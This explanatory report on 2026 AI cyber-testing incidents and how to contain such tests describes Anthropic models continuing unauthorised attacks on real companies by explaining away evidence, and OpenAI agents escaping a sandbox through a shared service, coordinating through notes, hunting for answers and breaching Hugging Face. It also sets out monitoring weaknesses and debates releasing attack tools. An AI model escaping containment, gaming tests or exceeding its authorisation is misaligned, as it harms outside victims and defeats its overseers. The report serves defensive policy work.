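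At first, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It wrote in July that Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat what it found as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence each time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of its task.

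Opus 4.7 failed differently, in that it recognised its target as a real company with the same name as the fictional one, but assumed the company had been included on purpose. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented this incident, but would protect less against a model that explains such evidence away.

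The research model chose to stop its attack, but in most reruns it continued. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents.

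Meta's case became public on 5 August. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had given the model unintended internet access. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment and monitoring, and how it authorised weaker safeguards during tests.

Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. They happened in May, also during an exercise run by Irregular, and the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's head of security engineering said her team had contacted the affected companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) includes the claim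 that Gemini took no data.

Irregular says it told the developers in late July and has since fixed the problems. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on how to run the tests or which safeguards they needed. One supplier's mistakes affected three of the world's largest AI developers, each of which could have checked the connection for itself.

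### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was worse in one respect, because its models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used flaws in that service that nobody knew about to get online, then looked for the test answers, which they guessed might be on Hugging Face.

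The test itself was part of the problem. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The agents had begun leaving one another notes on the internal service, although they were supposed to work separately. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked.

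One warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The overloaded service failed on 4 July, and investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

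Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after another alert on its network had led it to investigate.

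OpenAI concluded that weak containment was only part of the problem and that its models had also misbehaved. The models were trying to cheat, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. It shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. It also tightened its network controls, which slowed research (OpenAI, 2026).

Under the new rules, serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the staff who saw the June alert let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

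### How to contain a test

Suppose Tarn Valley wants to run an AI attacker on a copy of its office network. The most reliable protection is to disconnect the copy from everything else, but that works only if the model runs on the authority's own computers. A commercial model needs a connection to its developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers that allow only that connection by default. The authority should enforce this limit with a separate firewall that the agent can't reconfigure. The copy also should not share a file store, login system or update server with the real network, since OpenAI's models escaped through a shared internal service.

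Somebody then has to check the isolation before every run, because even careful builders miss things, as AISI did with the router in Zero Energy. A technician can try to reach an outside website and the real treatment plant from inside the copy, and confirm that both attempts fail. The technician should also make sure that the fictional companies don't share names with real ones, and that the task has a solution. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for a way out first, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one.

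Anthropic recommends writing the limits in the prompt as instructions rather than descriptions. "You have no internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a network cable plugged in, and a model that finds the connection may then treat the internet as part of the test. The instruction "Do not use the internet" would still apply. The prompt should also list the machines the agent may attack and the actions it may take.

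*Live monitoring* should cover network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. At Tarn Valley, a simple rule could end the run whenever the copy tries to contact an address that isn't on the list, regardless of the model's reasoning.

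The authority also needs to decide who may stop a test, and whoever is watching it should be able to. Letting an AI attacker run for an extra hour may harm another victim, which is worse than the afternoon wasted when a drill for human staff stops too early. The model needs a way to stop as well. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

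If something does get out, the authority should tell the affected organisation immediately, even before it fully understands what happened. Anthropic's experience suggests the victim may not know. An early call lets the victim change its passwords and save its records, and keeps it from searching for a criminal when the cause was a test. Tarn Valley should have the billing contractor's emergency number ready before the test starts.

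Using several safeguards can make escapes much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake leaves a connection open in one test in 50, and the AI always tries to use it. With weekly tests, the authority could expect about one escape a year. If a check before each run finds nine out of ten open connections, and the monitor stops four out of five attempts to use the rest, the AI would escape in one test in 2,500, or about once in 48 years. But this estimate holds only if the safeguards are independent. If the same technician sets up the network and checks it from the same outdated diagram, they may miss the same connection both times.

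### How ARTEX spread

The other danger is that attackers can misuse the testing tools, even if every test goes as planned. Attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks of its open release in July 2026.

ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer denied any part in the attacks and said that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". Future versions would be closed-source, and the open one would get no more updates. But other people already had copies, and Cox spoke to several who were still offering the tool to anyone.

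A later count found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the pages from which users control the tool, exposed on the internet. Of these, 7,596 (90%) were first seen after the removal. Some of these may have been installed before it, because researchers probably searched harder once ARTEX was in the news. The count doesn't measure the number of criminal users, because some consoles belong to researchers, companies testing themselves and curious people, and one person can run several. It also leaves out any consoles that attackers hid.

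TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported on 9 November that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed installations, with at least a tenth used alongside other malicious tools. That share is only a rough clue to how many users were suspicious, because professional testers also keep attack tools.

Attackers also abused CyberStrikeAI, and the security company ThreatBook discontinued it in November. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), independent copies are still available. Withdrawing a tool can keep attackers from benefiting from its author's future improvements, but they can still use the version they already have.

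### The argument over open tools

Small defenders would lose the most if such tools disappeared. A large bank can pay a red team or negotiate access to a restricted model. Tarn Valley can barely pay for two testers for two weeks, but a free tool would let its technician try the obvious routes into the network every month. Anyone can also inspect open code and run it without sending a map of the network to an outside company.

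While responding to an intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, though it doesn't object to safeguards on commercial models.

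Supporters of open tools can add that removing ARTEX mostly hurt honest users, because attackers already had it. A small utility company that wants it now has to download a copy from a stranger, who may have added malicious code.

The case against open tools is that they reduce the skill an attacker needs. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes the tool as automating hacking even for people with minimal computer skills, and the FBI describes it similarly. But most of ARTEX's named users are experienced groups, so a finding by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is a better example. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how Unit 42 found that an opportunistic attacker with no state programme behind him had built an automated operation from a permissive model, an open framework and published attack code. He needed some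 skill to put these parts together, whereas ARTEX comes already assembled.

Attackers can also get more use out of the same tool than defenders do. If 99 of every 100 users were honest and tested one network each, while the hundredth attacked 200 organisations, there would be about two attempted attacks for every network tested. Most of those attempts would fail, and one repair can keep out many later attackers, so the ratio alone doesn't establish that a release does more harm than good. But a large majority of honest users is not enough to make a release safe. Much depends on whether defenders fix what they find, and a utility that must wait for a planned shutdown can't do that quickly.

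The strongest objection to withholding a tool is that it may achieve little while Cairn, PentAGI and others remain free. That is a good reason not to expect much from ARTEX's removal, but a weaker reason to publish the next tool, particularly if it is easier to use or works better than those already available.

### Between open and closed

Under *vetted access*, a developer gives strong models to defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* that OpenAI then offered a specialised version of ChatGPT only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

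Such schemes can favour organisations that already have strong defences and admit others too late. Large technology companies were among the first members of Glasswing, although they already had some of the world's best security teams. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Tarn Valley should apply now, or have a shared security team apply on behalf of several utilities, so that it doesn't have to apply during an attack. Vetted users also have to contain the models they receive. Anthropic is preparing separate rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

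*Delayed release* gives defenders a head start. ARTEX's author could have offered it to a few hundred known testers first, learned what it could do and given software makers time to prepare. But a delay helps only defenders who act before it ends. If they get three months and Tarn Valley takes six to install an update, the authority will still be exposed when the tool comes out. A delay also loses its value once somebody else releases an equally capable tool.

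For a tool like ARTEX, a staged release looks better than publishing everything at once or withdrawing it later. It would make small defenders wait longer, but they would still get the tool if the early trials went well, and the author could change course if the trials went badly. Vetted access suits the strongest models better, because the developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers but can't stop someone from using a downloaded copy.

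Another option is to *publish results without methods*. AISI's report on Zero Energy gives the success rates, times, costs and faults in the range, which are of little use to an attacker. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, whose first judgement may be wrong. Anthropic changed its judgement of Claude's conduct after its first account of its incidents, once it had studied the evidence properly. Independent reviewers such as METR can partly solve this problem, because they have access to transcripts and staff that Anthropic could not safely open to everyone.

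Evaluators should publish what a reader needs to judge a result: the model and its safeguards, the number of runs, the budget, the starting access and anything that went wrong. They should also report escapes, including those that did no damage, because another company's test may contain the same mistake. They should send working attack code and the details of unrepaired flaws privately to the people who can fix them. If Tarn Valley's test finds a flaw in the billing contractor's system, the authority should tell the contractor that day, warn other utilities which connection to check, and keep the details private until the contractor has fixed the flaw.
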